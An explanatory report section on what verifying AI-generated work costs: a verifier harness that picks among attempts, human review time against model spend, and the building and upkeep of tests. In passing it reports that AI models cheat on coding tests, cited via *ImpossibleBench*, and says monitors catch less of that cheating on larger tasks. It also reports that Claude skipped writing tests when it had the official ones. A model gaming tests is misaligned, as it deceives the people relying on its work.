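Using VeriHarness to pick one of ten attempts gained 6.1 points over the average attempt when their overall answers differed, but only 0.6 when they were all the same. If every attempt is wrong, the system can only help by noticing the error and correcting it. The part that challenges claims the attempts agree on never overturned one that all ten had right, but it upheld many shared errors. In about 70% of these, it checked an earlier figure that was correct and missed a mistake in a later step.

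The team reduced this weakness by letting the model write new checking rules after it saw graded failures. One rule was not to treat a recalculation as confirmation just because it matched the attempts. Starting from human-written rules, this process added 6.8 points on APEX-Agents tasks held back from training. The process needs graded examples, so someone still has to supply correct judgments at the start.

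### What the loop's bill leaves out

A person may still need to review an accepted result. In the earlier example, the cheap model cost $0.30 per accepted result and the expensive one $1.26. Ten minutes of review at the average US wage of $33.54 an hour adds $5.59 to each.

| Cost | Cheap model | Expensive model |
|---|---|---|
| Model and automatic checks | $0.30 | $1.26 |
| Ten minutes of review | $5.59 | $5.59 |
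| Total per reviewed result | $5.89 | $6.85 |
| Total per usable result, if half are usable | $11.78 | $13.70 |

The review costs almost six times as much as the 96 cents saved on the model, so including it cuts the cheap model's saving from 76% to 14%. The saving disappears if the cheap model's patches each take over 1 minute 43 seconds longer to review, or 35 seconds longer if the reviewer is an engineer paid $100 an hour. It also disappears if reviewers accept half of the expensive model's patches but fewer than 43% of the cheap model's.

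Someone also has to build the verifier. To create SWE-bench Verified, three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and 500 were kept. That is about 5,100 reviews, or ten for each problem kept, and the later audit still found that at least 82 of the 500 were faulty. If the shop spends an eight-hour day writing tests at the average wage, the tests cost $268. At 96 cents per result, the cheap model has to produce about 280 accepted results to pay for them. The shop can ignore this cost if it already has the tests or would need them for the expensive model too.

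Tests also need maintenance. When the shop changes its delivery rules, a loop that still uses the old tests will reject correct patches and accept outdated ones. The accepted code may need extra work too. In *Building to the Test*, when Claude had no access to the official tests, it wrote 10 or 11 test files of its own in each run. In the six runs with access it wrote none, so whoever maintains those projects would have to write them later.

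Failed attempts can also do harm outside the loop. In the example, the cheap model fails four times for every success and the expensive one 0.25 times, a difference of 3.75 failures. If each failure does more than about 26 cents of damage, the extra failures wipe out the 96-cent saving. Sending one customer the wrong delivery date could easily cost more than that.

### Will checking become the bottleneck?

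As generation gets cheaper, checking makes up more of the total cost. In the example, a free model would cut the cost of a reviewed result only from $5.89 to $5.59. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) apply this idea to the whole economy. They argue that the cost of any work with measurable results is falling toward zero, and that growth will depend on people's capacity to check what AI produces.

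According to MIT Sloan, the researchers think time and experience limit people's capacity to check AI work, and AI has so far been used mostly for work that people can check quickly. Catalini expects companies to profit by understanding the risks of AI work and accepting liability for it.

The main objection is that AI makes checking cheaper too, but people still did much of the work in OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI used AI agents to run tests, read code and study failed attempts. It reports that models can now find flaws that were previously too expensive to look for on a large scale. Five engineers also reviewed each of the 286 tasks that an automatic filter had flagged, for a total of 1,430 reviews. The engineers judged 249 tasks to be broken, while the agents working with a researcher judged 200 to be broken. The engineers also cited tests that covered too little as the main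 problem more than twice as often as the agents and researcher did.

AI monitors have a similar limitation. In *ImpossibleBench*, they caught 86% to 89% of cheating on contest problems but only 42% to 65% on larger software tasks. They work best on the short, self-contained programs that are also easiest for a person to review.

Cheaper checking would make the choice of model matter more. If AI help cut the review in the example from ten minutes to two, each review would cost $1.12, which is still nearly four times the cheap model's bill. But the cheap model's saving would rise from 14% of the total to 40%.
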